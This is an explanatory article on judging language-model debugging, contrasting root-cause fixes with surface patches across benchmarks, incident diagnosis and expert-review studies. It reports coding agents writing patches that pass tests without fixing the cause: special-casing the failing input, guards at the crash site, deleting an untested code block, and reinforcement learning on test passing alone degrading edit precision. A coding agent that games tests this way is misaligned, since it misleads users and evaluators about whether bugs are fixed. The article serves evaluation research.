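# Root causes and surface patches: how to judge and improve debugging by language models

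## Symptoms, causes and the ways to search for them

Debugging means finding out why a program misbehaves and changing the program to stop the misbehavior. The symptom is the failure someone observes, such as a crash, a wrong output, an alert or a failing test. The root cause is the fault whose correction stops that failure and any others the same fault produces. A surface patch is a change that removes the symptom but leaves the root cause in place. A language model asked to repair a program can correct the root cause or write a surface patch, and the results look alike at first glance because the symptom is gone in both cases.

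Zeller's *Causes and Effects in Computer Programs* describes four steps from defect to failure. A programmer writes a defect into the code. Some input makes the program execute the defect. The execution leaves part of the program's state wrong, which Zeller calls an infection, and the infection spreads as later steps compute with the wrong values. The failure occurs when the wrong state reaches something that a user or a test can observe. This sequence of events, from root cause to symptom, is the cause chain. Every failure comes from an infection, and every infection from a defect. But a program that never fails may still contain defects, because no input has reached them or because a later step overwrites the wrong values before anybody sees them.

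Engineers who study dependable systems use other words for much the same thing. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues distinguish faults, errors and failures, where an error is the part of a system's state that is wrong. They add that when several systems work together and system A fails, its bad output enters system B as an external fault and starts another chain there.

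### A price parser and its repairs

Suppose that a shop keeps its orders in one system, which exports the prices every night as text. A second program reads the text and adds the prices up:

```python
def parse_price(text):
    if text.isdigit():
        return int(text)
    return None

def total(texts):
    result = 0
    for text in texts:
        result += parse_price(text)
    return result
```

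Tonight's file holds two prices, "300" and "1,200". The parser accepts only digits, so it converts the first price to a number but returns `None`, Python's null value, for the second because of the comma. The function `total` then crashes when it tries to add `None` to 300. The error message points to that addition, although `total` has no fault.

The quickest repair is a guard in `total` that skips empty values. The crash stops, but the program prints 300 instead of 1,500. This surface patch is arguably worse than the crash, because people notice a crash, while a plausible wrong total can go unnoticed in the accounts for months. The better repair is to make `parse_price` remove the comma before converting the text to a number. The total is then 1,500, and any other function that calls the parser also benefits.

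A prompt in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) forbids three familiar kinds of surface patch: swallowing exceptions, putting a default value where a computation went wrong, and treating the failing example as a special case. The special case is the worst of these here, because a line that returns 1200 whenever the text is exactly "1,200" gives the correct total for tonight's file and passes every test that uses only tonight's prices. If tomorrow's file has a price of "2,500", the program crashes again. Evaluators can catch this with a variant test, which is hidden from the model and triggers the same root cause through another input or path. A file with "2,500" in it would work, provided that the test checks the total and not just whether the program crashes.

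If the program had run for two years without trouble, somebody may have changed a setting in the ordering system so that it now writes a comma into every price above 999. Nothing in the parser's code refers to this setting, which is an external fault for the adding program in the sense of Avižienis and colleagues. Other programs that read the same export may also be failing, and correcting the parser doesn't help them. People can disagree about whether the parser or the setting is then the root cause.

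### Backward tracing and lateral exploration

Backward tracing means following a failure from its symptom back to the point where the program's state first went wrong. *Fixing the Defect*, a chapter of Zeller's textbook *Why Programs Fail*, gives the procedure: start with the wrong value that defines the failure, use the dependences in the source code to list where that value could have come from, and check each possible origin by observation. In the example, the wrong value is `None`. It can only have come from `parse_price`, which received a readable price and returned nothing, so the state went wrong there.

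Tracing dependences through the code also has a limit, because they lead back to a text file and end there. Someone who accepts "1,200" as a reasonable way to write a price has no reason to look further. Finding the export setting takes lateral exploration, which is considering causes in other components, layers or kinds of fault than the one first suspected. Here it would mean asking which system writes the file, whether its format has changed, and whether a new version of some library treats numbers differently. Comparing tonight's file with last week's takes a minute and would show whether the format has changed.

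Lateral exploration alone produces only suspected causes. Zeller holds that only an experiment can prove a cause. The programmer changes the suspected cause, runs the program again and sees whether the failure goes away. Switching the export setting back would be such an experiment. But the guard in `total` also passes this test if "the failure" means only the crash, so the experiment must also check the total. Zeller warns that a change that stops one failure may not stop related ones.

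A hard bug can need both kinds of search because its cause tends to be far from the symptom. Li and Coblenz (2026), in *A Grounded Theory of Debugging in Professional Software Engineering Practice*, cite a survey of developers in which the distance between the root cause and the incorrect behaviour was especially large for the bugs that were hardest to fix. A long chain between cause and symptom has more places to stop too early and is more likely to cross from one component into another. *DistDebug-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on bugs in distributed systems, has examples of both difficulties. One bug was in ZooKeeper, software that coordinates clusters of machines. The issue report stressed the behaviour of the quorum, the group of servers that must agree, and agents often narrowed their search early to the quorum subdirectory, while the fault was in a file in the wider server code.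 This is an example of anchoring, which means settling on one explanation early and failing to test others. Agents also often followed the right chain but stopped at the code that raised the exception, without asking what earlier state had made the exception possible.

People combine the two searches rather loosely. Li and Coblenz observed seven professional developers working on their own codebases and analysed recordings of five more who stream their programming live. Together, the sessions covered 17 debugging tasks and about 11 hours. On average, the developers spent 12% of their time reproducing the failure, 57% building a mental model of what was going on, 13% writing a fix and 18% validating it. In 9 of the 17 tasks, they went back to diagnosis after testing a first fix.

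The developers voiced vague speculations rather than formal hypotheses and refined them as they learned more. They tried to learn only as much about the system as the repair required. Many began by tracing backward from the failure to a likely file or module. Once the area was small, they switched to forward tracing, which is reading or running the code in the order of execution. One developer suspected in turn a conflict between components, a bug in the submit function, the parser on the server and the connection. To avoid jumping to conclusions, this developer held off checking any of these and worked down through the layers of the application until the fault turned up in a piece of TypeScript syntax. Another, who knew less than 5% of a kernel codebase of more than a million lines, searched the version history for the change that had introduced the bug. The sample was only seven developers,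 a researcher was watching them, and some sessions began late or ended before the developer had found the cause. The percentages are therefore rough, but diagnosis clearly outweighed fixing.

### How a coding agent works

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code in a loop until it submits a patch. The model only produces text. A surrounding program, called the scaffold or harness, executes each command the model writes and adds the output to the text the model reads before writing the next one. The agent typically has little to start from. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) points out that it gets the issue text, in which a user describes a symptom and may or may not hint at the cause.

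The trajectory is the full record of the agent's actions and their results. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of step in it: actions, results, and thoughts, in which the model writes out its reasoning. For close reading, the paper divides a trajectory into five phases: diagnosis, reproduction of the problem, hypothesis and plan, implementation, and verification. If verification fails, the agent may repeat earlier phases. A patch records only the agent's final changes, while the trajectory also shows which files it opened and what other explanations it wrote down.

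The same study compared patches by three agents, OpenHands, SWE-agent and Prometheus, with the reference patches, the fixes that each project's own developers made. The agents ran on models from 2024 and 2025, including Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Even in the failed runs, 72–81% had edited the right files, so an agent can evidently find the right file and still misunderstand the bug. In one issue in Django, a Python web framework, fields with a fixed list of choices returned values of an unexpected type. SWE-agent and OpenHands both reproduced the bug, but SWE-agent then tried to change how the classes store their values when Python creates them, and OpenHands focused on database queries and field validation. Only Prometheus solved the issue, by changing how the values turn into text and how the field converts them.

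### What passing the tests shows

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, was the usual benchmark for coding agents from 2024 on. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes its construction and scoring. OpenAI selected the issues from SWE-bench, which draws on 12 code repositories, after 93 software developers had checked 1,699 of its tasks for vague descriptions and unfair tests. The agent receives the issue text and the code as it stood before the repair, but never sees the tests. A patch counts only if it passes every test in two sets. FAIL_TO_PASS tests, which fail on the old code and pass with the reference patch, check that the agent's patch fixes the reported problem. PASS_TO_PASS tests, which pass both before and after the reference patch, check that the agent's patch has not broken something else.

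How much this proves depends on the tests. In the price example, the guard passes a test that only checks for a crash, and the special case passes even a test that requires 1,500 for tonight's file. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) describes a real patch that resembles the guard. When automatic evaluation was off, SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, rejected points with ordinary coordinates and wrongly reported that the coordinates were imaginary. In that mode, whatever the input, the function that extracts the imaginary part returned a value that Python treats as true. The reference patch explicitly checks whether the imaginary part is zero. A patch from a tool named CodeStory instead skipped the whole check whenever evaluation was off. It passed the tests, but SymPy would then accept points with imaginary coordinates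 in that mode.

Wang and colleagues examined the passing patches of three tools. When they ran all of the project's tests, 7.8% of these patches failed. The benchmark had missed the failures because it runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their own fix. On newly generated tests, 29.6% of the passing patches behaved differently from the reference patch. A difference need not be an error, so they inspected 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6% of them certainly incorrect, which extrapolates to about 11% of all passing patches. Most passing patches were therefore probably sound, but passing the benchmark does not show which ones.

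For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects reviewed patches from five models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude 4.5 Sonnet. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the benchmark's tests, even after METR adjusted for the fact that they accepted only 68% of the original human fixes. Their reasons ranged from poor style to failure to solve the issue, so the rejection rate doesn't measure how many of the patches were surface patches.

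The benchmark has since lost much of its value for the strongest models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that one model often failed. It found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them, and many of these tasks had tests that reject correct patches. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could also reproduce reference patches from memory, and a model that does this can pass without diagnosing the bug. OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor. It withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken, some because their tests covered so little that incomplete fixes passed.

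### Diagnosing incidents in running systems

Much debugging concerns live systems, where the first task is to find the faulty part. A large web application consists of many services that call one another, and when one breaks, the errors often appear in the services that depend on it. The survey *SoK* (2025) lists the evidence as logs (the messages each service writes), traces (the paths of single requests between services) and metrics (measurements over time, such as error rates). In an incident from *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), a shop's inventory service had no running copies of its program behind its network address. It raised no errors of its own, but its request count collapsed. The shopping cart, which calls it, showed a rising error rate and logged "Connection refused". One agent that wrote its own database queries followed the broken connection to the inventory service, while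 another, whose fixed procedure never read the logs, identified the cart as the cause. Anchoring occurs here too. In a case from *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026), an agent fixed on an advertising service that was always noisy, but the root cause was a storage node of the database, a layer below. Researchers can know the true cause for certain by using fault injection, which means breaking a working system on purpose.

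## Deciding what counts as the root cause

Most bugs come from ordinary work rather than fault injection, so nobody knows their true cause for certain. To judge whether a patch is a surface patch or a diagnosis is wrong, an evaluator must first choose something to compare it with. Researchers use three standards: the place the reference patch changed, a fault they injected themselves, and a cause that people annotated and confirmed by experiment. The same patch can be right by one standard and wrong by another.

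### The place the reference patch changed

The reference patch is the easiest standard to use, because every repaired bug in a public project comes with one. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localization in Python Programs* (2023) calls it customary to treat the locations modified by the programmers' patch as the location of the fault. Evaluators can apply this rule to thousands of bugs without reading any of them.

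The rule is hard to apply when a patch only adds lines, because a missing line has no location in the faulty program. A common solution is to treat the line after the insertion as the faulty one. In the price parser, the better repair inserts a line that removes the comma, so this solution would place the fault in the harmless `if` statement that follows. *From Finding to Fixing* (2026) reports at least one place where the reference patch only adds lines in 262 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and in 543 of 854 bugs in Defects4J, a collection of Java bugs.

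Many bugs also have several good repairs in different places. Majgaonkar and colleagues found that more than 90% of passing patches changed the same files as the reference patch, but only 21–34% changed the same functions. An evaluator who required changes to the same functions would have rejected 66–79% of the passing patches.

*INQUEST* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent that searches for faulty code using an issue report and the logs pasted into it. The answer key for each of the 38,001 reports is the set of non-test files that the fix changed, which the paper acknowledges is "a proxy for causation". Developers often tidy up other files while they fix a bug, or harden them against a recurrence, and occasionally the repaired file is not where the defect originated. The key also becomes more lenient as fixes get larger, because more files count as correct. The agent,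 running on Qwen3.8-27B, ranked a changed file first for 68.6% of 26,544 reports. This figure measures how often it found a file the developers changed, which is usually but not always where the cause was.

Even so, where the code was fixed is a far better guide to the root cause than where the symptom appeared. In one of the reports, Kafka, a system for passing messages between programs, wrongly marked a disk as offline. The stack trace, which lists the function calls in progress when the program failed, pointed to code that had tried to use a closed file. The developers fixed the log manager, which had allowed a log to be deleted while another part of the program was still writing it to disk. In 49% of the reports, the text named none of the files that the fix changed. *Casper* (2015) similarly found that the stack trace did not contain the location of the fix in 7 of 14 crashes on null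 values.

### A fault injected on purpose

When researchers inject a fault into code, they know which line is wrong because they changed it. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) put one or two small faults into each of 400 correct Python functions, so reversing the change is a known minimal repair. They tested models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

A known fault can still have more than one correct repair. The researchers inspected 100 passing repairs that were much larger than the reversal. Of those they could classify, 82.3% contained unnecessary edits, and the rest were valid alternative fixes. An evaluator who accepted only the reversal would have marked these alternatives as wrong.

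The greater weakness is a lack of realism. The functions had 10.4 executable lines on average, and no minimal repair changed more than two lines. When symptom and cause are this close together, a good score doesn't show that a model could trace a failure through several components.

### A cause annotated and confirmed by experiment

The third standard still uses real bugs but separates the cause from the repair. Shi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Software History to Executable Regression Tasks* that a repair may add a guard, or adjust how later code handles a value, while the cause lies elsewhere. They work with regressions, which are bugs that a particular change introduced into working code.

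They first check that the developers' tests fail on the buggy version and pass on the repaired one. An agent running on DeepSeek V4 Flash then reads the test failures, the change that introduced the bug and the developers' fix. It names the lines it considers the root cause, writes its own repair, preferably at those lines, and reruns the tests. Finally, two master's students independently check the lines, the repair and the causal explanation, correct them where necessary, and settle disagreements by discussion.

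One of their examples comes from Checkmk, a program that monitors computer networks. When Checkmk has no direct information about a network link, it should look at the traffic counters and report UP or UNKNOWN. During a refactoring, somebody replaced `None` with an empty list as the marker for missing information. A later check treated any list, even an empty one, as real information, so Checkmk reported DOWN. The developers fixed the bug by restoring `None`. If they had instead changed the later check to treat an empty list as missing information, anyone using the reference patch as the standard would have placed the fault in that check. Annotators who look for the cause in the change that introduced the bug would point to the refactored code with either fix.

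Of 522 candidate regressions, 172 passed validation, and 153 of those received an annotated cause. The other 19 had no suitable change in the program's own code, for example because the regression came from a new version of a library. The standard therefore leaves out some of the causes that lateral exploration is meant to find. The students also saw the agent's proposal before giving their own verdict, so they may have anchored on it.

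Shi and colleagues tested ten models in three agents on 83 of these bugs. At the standard settings, GPT-5.6 Sol in Claude Code had the best repair rate, 57 of 83 (68.7%). No combination of model and agent named exactly the annotated root-cause lines for more than 17 bugs (20.5%). The two tasks had different inputs, so this gap doesn't establish that the agents repaired many bugs without understanding them. For a repair, the agent received a description of the symptom. To find the lines, it had to review a code change without any description of a failure. An exact match is also a strict criterion, since 13 of the bugs had 11 or more root-cause lines. Averaged over the three agents, GPT-5.6 Sol found at least one of the lines in 44.2% of cases.

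### The counterfactual test and the guard

This kind of confirmation relies on Zeller's counterfactual test, which is to change only the suspected cause and run the program again. If the failure continues, the suspected cause was not the cause, or at least not the only one. If the failure stops, the suspected cause was necessary for it but may not be the root cause. Breaking the cause chain at any link stops the symptom, so even a guard at the crash site can pass the test.

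*Cause Clue Clauses* (2010) shows this with BugAssist, a tool that lists the lines where a change could make a failing run satisfy its assertion, a condition the program is supposed to meet. The researchers put a wrong constant into line 2 of one program. BugAssist listed line 2 in every run, but it also listed line 34, which returns the final value. The researchers rejected changing line 34 as a fix because a change there can make the assertion true whatever the rest of the program does.

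We can exclude the guard by also requiring that the root cause be where correct state goes in and wrong state comes out. `parse_price` meets this condition, but `total` doesn't, because the value it receives is already wrong.

The condition also catches a cleverer guard. Suppose that whenever `total` receives `None`, it removes the comma from the text and converts it again. The total is now 1,500, and tests that check only `total` will pass, even with other prices. But `parse_price` still returns `None` to every other function that calls it. To detect this, an evaluator has to check what `parse_price` returns or run other code that depends on it, as a good variant test does.

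### Where to stop along the chain

The extra condition works only if people agree on which state is correct. *RCABench* (2023) describes a general case in which function A produces data according to one rule, function B expects another, and B fails. A programmer can correct either function. The shop has the same problem with its commas.

A written agreement about the format would determine which one is the root cause. If it requires exported prices to contain only digits, the root cause is the export setting, and if it allows commas, the root cause is the parser. Without an agreement, both answers are defensible, and a fair evaluator accepts both or chooses one before seeing what the model did. At the time of *RCABench*, evaluators wrote their answer keys by trying to think of every possible patch. They sometimes missed some, so their keys differed.

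Someone could also trace the chain further back and ask who changed the setting and why no review caught it. Those are good questions after an incident, but patching the code won't answer them. A workable approach is to stop at the earliest violation of an agreed rule that the person or agent doing the repair can fix. If the chain clearly begins further back, in a system the agent can't change, the agent should say so in its report.

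Sometimes a guard is the right repair. *RCABench* describes a vulnerability in Libjpeg, a library that reads JPEG images. The library used a null pointer because no code checked for one. The missing check is itself the fault, since files from strangers may be malformed. A guard is also reasonable when the proper repair has to wait. If nobody can change the export setting before tomorrow, `total` can set the unreadable price aside and alert someone, which the original guard doesn't do.

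A patch can also look defensive without being a surface patch. For example, Majgaonkar and colleagues examined SymPy issue 12236, in which dividing polynomials gave a wrong answer. The tentative diagnosis from SWE-agent, running on Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, was that SymPy was using whole-number division where it needed fractions. Its patch compares the simplified value with the original and keeps the original number type if the two are not mathematically identical. The reference patch instead improves a utility function that converts fractions to polynomials. Majgaonkar and colleagues judge that SWE-agent's patch shows less mathematical knowledge but achieves the desired fix.

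The other two agents also reproduced the error, but both attributed it to how the `apart` function handles symbols. Prometheus, which ran on GPT-4o or Devstral Medium depending on the set of issues, changed that code and caused recursion errors. It then added more code to handle these errors and never reconsidered its hypothesis in several rounds of reasoning. OpenHands, in a version from October 2024 with a Claude Sonnet model, produced a patch that gave the expected output in its own tests but failed the project's test of polynomial division.

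SWE-agent changed the wrong place if the reference patch is the standard, but its fix passes the counterfactual test. Its check keeps the right value, whereas the guard in `total` hides a wrong one. However, other parts of SymPy may still get wrong results if they call the utility function with similar fractions, and the benchmark's tests don't rule that out. The agents differed in their hypothesis about the division. The patch's defensive style doesn't show whether it fixes the root cause.

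### The Precise Debugging Benchmark

Zhu, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, inject faults and apply a counterfactual test to each one. They start from correct solutions to the Python tasks in two older benchmarks, BigCodeBench and LiveCodeBench. A language model inserts, deletes or replaces one line, and the researchers keep the changed program only if it fails the tests. They then put up to four of these faults into one program, at least three lines apart so that they are unlikely to interact. This gave 7,591 programs. The researchers then removed those that at least seven of nine models had repaired perfectly, which left a harder set of 5,751. A separate set of 256 programs has faults that span two to four adjacent lines.

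To score a patch, the evaluator takes the complete reference repair, removes its correction of one fault and inserts the model's edit from the same place. If the program passes the tests, the model has fixed that fault. The evaluator repeats this for every fault and calculates two numbers:

- Bug recall is the number of faults fixed, divided by the number of faults injected.
- Edit precision is the number of edited lines that those fixes needed, divided by all the lines the model edited. A fix in the single-line set may need up to two lines more than the reference and still get full credit for them.

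Suppose the price program has two injected faults. The line that removes commas is missing from `parse_price`, and `total` starts counting at 1 instead of 0. One model restores both lines and adds six lines of unnecessary input checks. Its recall is 2/2, or 100%, and its precision is 2/8, or 25%. Another model corrects the starting value but handles the comma with a two-line guard in `total`. The guard gets no credit because the program still prints 300, so this model's recall is 1/2, or 50%, and its precision is 1/3, or about 33%. The cleverer guard would make the program pass the tests but would probably get no credit either, because the scoring is based on edits at or around the injected fault.

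For all but the last four models, the table gives results on all 7,591 programs. *PreciseCoder* (Zhan, Chai and colleagues, 2026) later tested those four on 1,205 programs from the same collection, so small differences between the two groups of models mean little.

| Model | Programs | Tests passed | Edit precision | Bug recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 7,591 | 81.9% | 78.1% | 85.7% |
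| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7,591 | 83.8% | 77.9% | 87.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 7,591 | 77.4% | 73.5% | 82.4% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 7,591 | 73.0% | 65.8% | 78.8% |
| Grok-Code-Fast | 7,591 | 67.1% | 63.8% | 73.2% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 7,591 | 80.8% | 61.3% | 81.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7,591 | 78.2% | 58.6% | 76.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 7,591 | 84.7% | 56.0% | 77.5% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 7,591 | 82.0% | 50.3% | 77.8% |
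| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,205 | 86.1% | 61.5% | 87.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,205 | 82.0% | 53.5% | 82.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1,205 | 76.1% | 57.8% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 1,205 | 75.3% | 55.3% | 78.2% |

Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.1-Codex passed the tests equally often, but about half of the lines GPT-5.1-Codex edited were unnecessary. On the harder set, its precision was 39.7%, compared with 71.8% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The nine older models got these results after being told to make minimal edits. Without that instruction, on a sample of 500 programs, the precision of Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by 40 percentage points, and that of GPT-5.1-Codex was below 20%.

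A patch with low precision may still fix the root cause. A model that rewrites the whole program may remove every fault in it, but the patch gives no evidence that the model found any of them. The researchers sorted the edits counted as unnecessary in a sample of passing patches. About two thirds changed code that was already correct, 9.8% added redundant guards, 7.8% regenerated the whole solution, and 1.9% repaired a real bug in the supposedly correct solution. The recall scores also contain errors. Recall was below 100% in 16.5% of the passing patches they examined, mostly because the model had restructured so much that the scoring could not match its edits to the faults. In a fifth of these cases, the fault had more than one minimal repair.

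More attempts helped only in part. On 500 programs from the harder set, models could revise a failed patch up to three times, seeing either only their earlier attempts or the tests and error messages as well. According to the paper's abstract, neither precision nor recall improved substantially. In the detailed results, though, test scores and recall rose consistently, while precision stayed level or fell. The models used the tests and error messages to get a passing program rather than to narrow down the fault. Precision was often lower with this feedback than without it, and even Claude Code, the most precise of the agents, reached only about 50%.

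Zhan and colleagues trace this habit to training. They trained Qwen3.5-4B by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and is rewarded for success. When they rewarded it only for passing the tests, its pass rate rose from 36.5% to 55.1%, but its precision fell from 35.8% to 30.0%. The share of bug-free programs it left unchanged also fell, from 30.6% to 19.3%. When they added a score based on the counterfactual test to the reward, the model reached a pass rate of 55.3% and a precision of 64.9%, and it left 48.0% of the bug-free programs unchanged.

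## Judging whether a patch removes the cause

The Precise Debugging Benchmark can score a patch fault by fault because its researchers injected the faults themselves. For a patch to a real bug, an evaluator can use four other checks, each taking more effort than the one before: a test that targets the cause, variant tests, a search for the same fault in similar code, and expert review.

### Tests at the level of the cause

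A bug report describes a symptom, so a test based on the report tends to check only the symptom. A test at the level of the cause calls the code where the program's state first went wrong and checks what comes out. For the price example, the two tests look like this:

```python
def test_symptom():
    assert total(["300", "1,200"]) == 1500

def test_cause():
    assert parse_price("1,200") == 1200
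```

The guard that converts the price a second time inside `total` passes the first test but fails the second. Someone who knows the cause can write such a test in a minute, and it runs almost instantly.

Both tests still pass if `parse_price` treats "1,200" as a special case. `test_cause` can also fail on a sound repair, because it is based on an assumption about where the cause is. For example, it fails if the shop corrects the export setting and leaves the parser unchanged.

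Tests that never reach the cause let many bad patches through. *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (Ho, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on repairing 200 regressions in Java and Python projects. In the best set-up, 107 of its patches passed the tests, but only 39 of those were correct. In one Java bug, a function took a maximum in two places where it needed a minimum. The model corrected the first place and deleted the whole block of code around the second. The patch passed because that block runs only if a certain file exists, and no test creates the file.

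### Variant tests

Variant tests catch the special case because they use other inputs. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes a careful way to write them. The paper covers security holes in software with a built-in language model. Some of these are "LLM-in-the-loop" vulnerabilities, which an attacker can exploit only through the model's output or decisions.

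For each vulnerability, the researchers turn the published exploit into a test and then look for other exploits of the same root cause. They keep a new exploit only if it works on the vulnerable version and fails on the developers' repaired version. If an exploit depends on what the built-in model writes, the test replays a fixed malicious output so that the result doesn't change between runs. A patch must also pass tests of normal functions, which rules out patches that block everything. The collection has 429 security tests for 116 vulnerabilities.

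The extra tests exposed an incomplete patch for CVE-2024-3402, a vulnerability in the chat program ChuanhuChatGPT. The program displayed a language model's answers as web content without removing dangerous code, so a malicious answer could run a script in the reader's browser. One agent's patch neutralised such code in the loop that prepares messages for display, which blocked three variants of the attack. But messages that already carried the program's own formatting skipped the loop, and one attack still got through that way. The reference patch cleans messages at the last step before display, which all of them pass through.

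Ma and colleagues tested five agents with GPT-4o, GPT-5.2-Codex, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M2.5. On average, the agents repaired 25.8% of the LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities. Patches that preserved the normal functions but still allowed at least one attack made up 27.1% to 44.4% of the failures, depending on the agent.

The rule for keeping a variant excludes from the tests any attack that gets past the reference patch, so if that patch is incomplete, a model's patch with the same gap looks complete.

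A fuzzer, a program that changes an input at random thousands of times and watches for crashes, can test a patch without a reference patch. Wang, Basque and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, used one on 178 vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs. For each vulnerability, the fuzzer spent 12 hours producing variants of the input that had caused the original crash. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had written 174 patches that stopped the original crash and passed the project's tests. With 21 of these patches (12%), a variant still crashed the program.

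Fuzzing can reject a sound patch, because a variant sometimes crashes the program through a different bug. More importantly, this kind of fuzzing detects only crashes, so it would never reject the guard that makes `total` print 300 instead of 1,500, however long it ran.

### Parallel code that shares the fault

Programmers often write several pieces of code on the same pattern, and a mistake in one is likely to be in the others. MariaDB, a database system, has three functions for sequences, which are objects that generate consecutive numbers. `NEXTVAL` fetches the next number, `SETVAL` sets the current one and `LASTVAL` returns the last one. The server crashed if a query passed `NEXTVAL` a name defined in the query itself instead of the name of a sequence. The developers added a check to `NEXTVAL` and a test that calls it. They did not add the check to the other two functions, so replacing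 `NEXTVAL(x)` with `SETVAL(x, 1)` in the old query could still crash the server.

*Fix One, Miss Another* (Rong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls these sibling bugs and presents Reaper, a tool that searches for them. Given an old fix, a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, identifies which construct in SQL, the language of database queries, triggered the bug and the rule for correct behaviour that the fix implies. Reaper then looks up related constructs in the SQL grammar, puts each of them into the old query and runs it. Related constructs may legitimately behave differently, so Reaper reports a bug only if the failure resembles the old one, the rule behind the old fix applies to the new construct, and the result breaks that rule.

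Reaper used 4,487 old fixes in MariaDB, MySQL, OceanBase and CockroachDB to find 61 previously unknown bugs, 57 of which developers have confirmed. Only 11 caused crashes or fatal errors. The other 50 made the database do something wrong without stopping, which is harder to notice. For example, CockroachDB's developers had corrected `make_date` to reject the year 0, but the related function `make_timestamp` still accepted the 13th month of 2013 and returned a day in January 2014.

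The fix to `NEXTVAL` removed the fault behind the reported crash, so it wasn't a surface patch, but `SETVAL` and `LASTVAL` had their own copies of the fault. Searching for other copies of a fault therefore tests whether a repair is complete, and it can find copies that variant tests miss. The rule that Ma and colleagues use would have excluded a test with `SETVAL` because the repaired version still crashed on it.

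Human developers made these incomplete fixes, so the 61 bugs can't show how often language models do the same. Liu, He and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs*, using a benchmark of 46 access-control vulnerabilities, which let users of a web application read or change things they have no right to. For each vulnerability, they first listed every place that shared the root cause, such as the operations for reading, updating and deleting the same record. Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.8, left at least one such place unprotected in 9.0% of its patches, and Codex, running on GPT-5.5, did so in 3.0%. The true rates may be higher, because the researchers looked for missed places only in patches that had failed a test and counted all passing patches as complete.

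Patches are much less likely to miss a place that needs changing when the model can see more code. The researchers also tested eight models without a full coding agent. When these models received only the files that the official patch changes, 16.6% of their patches missed a place. When they could request other files, the share fell to 5.6%.

An evaluator can run a simple version of this check by searching the code for functions that resemble the repaired one and trying the original trigger on each. This search will miss code that has the same fault but looks different.

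### Expert review

Experts can judge what no test covers. Wang and colleagues used them to compare Codex with their own agent, Kumushi, which records what the program does on many crashing inputs and shows the model the 20 functions most likely to matter. Both agents ran on GPT-5.2, and the automated checks could not separate them:

| Result | Codex | Kumushi |
|---|---|---|
| No patch that stopped the crash and passed the project's tests | 4 | 3 |
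| Patch passed these checks, but a variant still crashed | 21 | 23 |
| Patch passed every automated check | 153 | 152 |
| Of these, experts saw a root-cause fix | 119 | 129 |
| Of these, experts saw a surface patch | 34 | 23 |

The experts were eight graduate students with research experience in software security, and three of them judged each bug. They first reproduced the crash and worked out the root cause themselves. Each then labelled the patches alone, without knowing which agent had written them, and gave a written reason. They could consult the developers' patch but did not treat it as the correct answer. Finally, they compared the two patches for the same bug and preferred a root-cause fix to a surface patch. If both patches fixed the root cause, they preferred the one that corrected the broken rule more exactly or, if that didn't separate them, the one with fewer unrelated changes.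 A majority of the three decided the result.

They judged 57 of the 305 patches (18.7%) to be surface patches, although all 57 had passed the project's tests and survived 12 hours of fuzzing. The most common type, with 20 cases, was a guard at the crash site. Codex wrote 13 of those and Kumushi 7. Three patches, all by Codex, only blocked the particular trigger.

One of Codex's guards was in libsndfile, a library that reads audio files. A malformed file had a block size that didn't fit its number of channels, which made the decoding loop write past the end of a buffer. Codex worked out the rule for valid block sizes in its reasoning, but after reading more of the surrounding code, it dropped most of the rule and limited the writes inside the loop instead. This stops the crash, but the library still tries to decode many files that break the rule. Kumushi's patch rejects such files before decoding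 begins.

Some checks on a limit do remove the root cause, however, and they made up 85 of the 248 root-cause fixes. In libxml2, a library for XML files, both agents patched the same spot, where the parser moves its reading position back by one and can end up before the start of the text. Kumushi limited the step so that this can never happen. Codex prevented it only when the parser was already marked as finished, and the experts called that a surface patch.

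Codex did better on a bug in mruby, a version of the Ruby language. The compiler set the target of a jump and then replaced a two-byte instruction with a three-byte one, so the jump landed in the middle of an instruction. Much later, the program read past the end of a table. Codex wrote its own tool to display the compiled instructions, noticed that they had shifted by one byte and corrected the compiler. Kumushi only added a check before the read, because nothing in its records of the crash led back to the compiler.

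In the direct comparison of 144 bugs, the experts preferred Kumushi's patch for 68 and Codex's for 39, and called 37 equal. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0065), but the smaller gap in the share of root-cause fixes, 84.9% for Kumushi and 77.8% for Codex, could be. Kumushi's prompt also included guidelines for good fixes, which Codex didn't get, so Kumushi's analysis of the crashes may not explain all of its advantage. Kumushi cost $4.02 per bug on average, compared with $0.86 for Codex.

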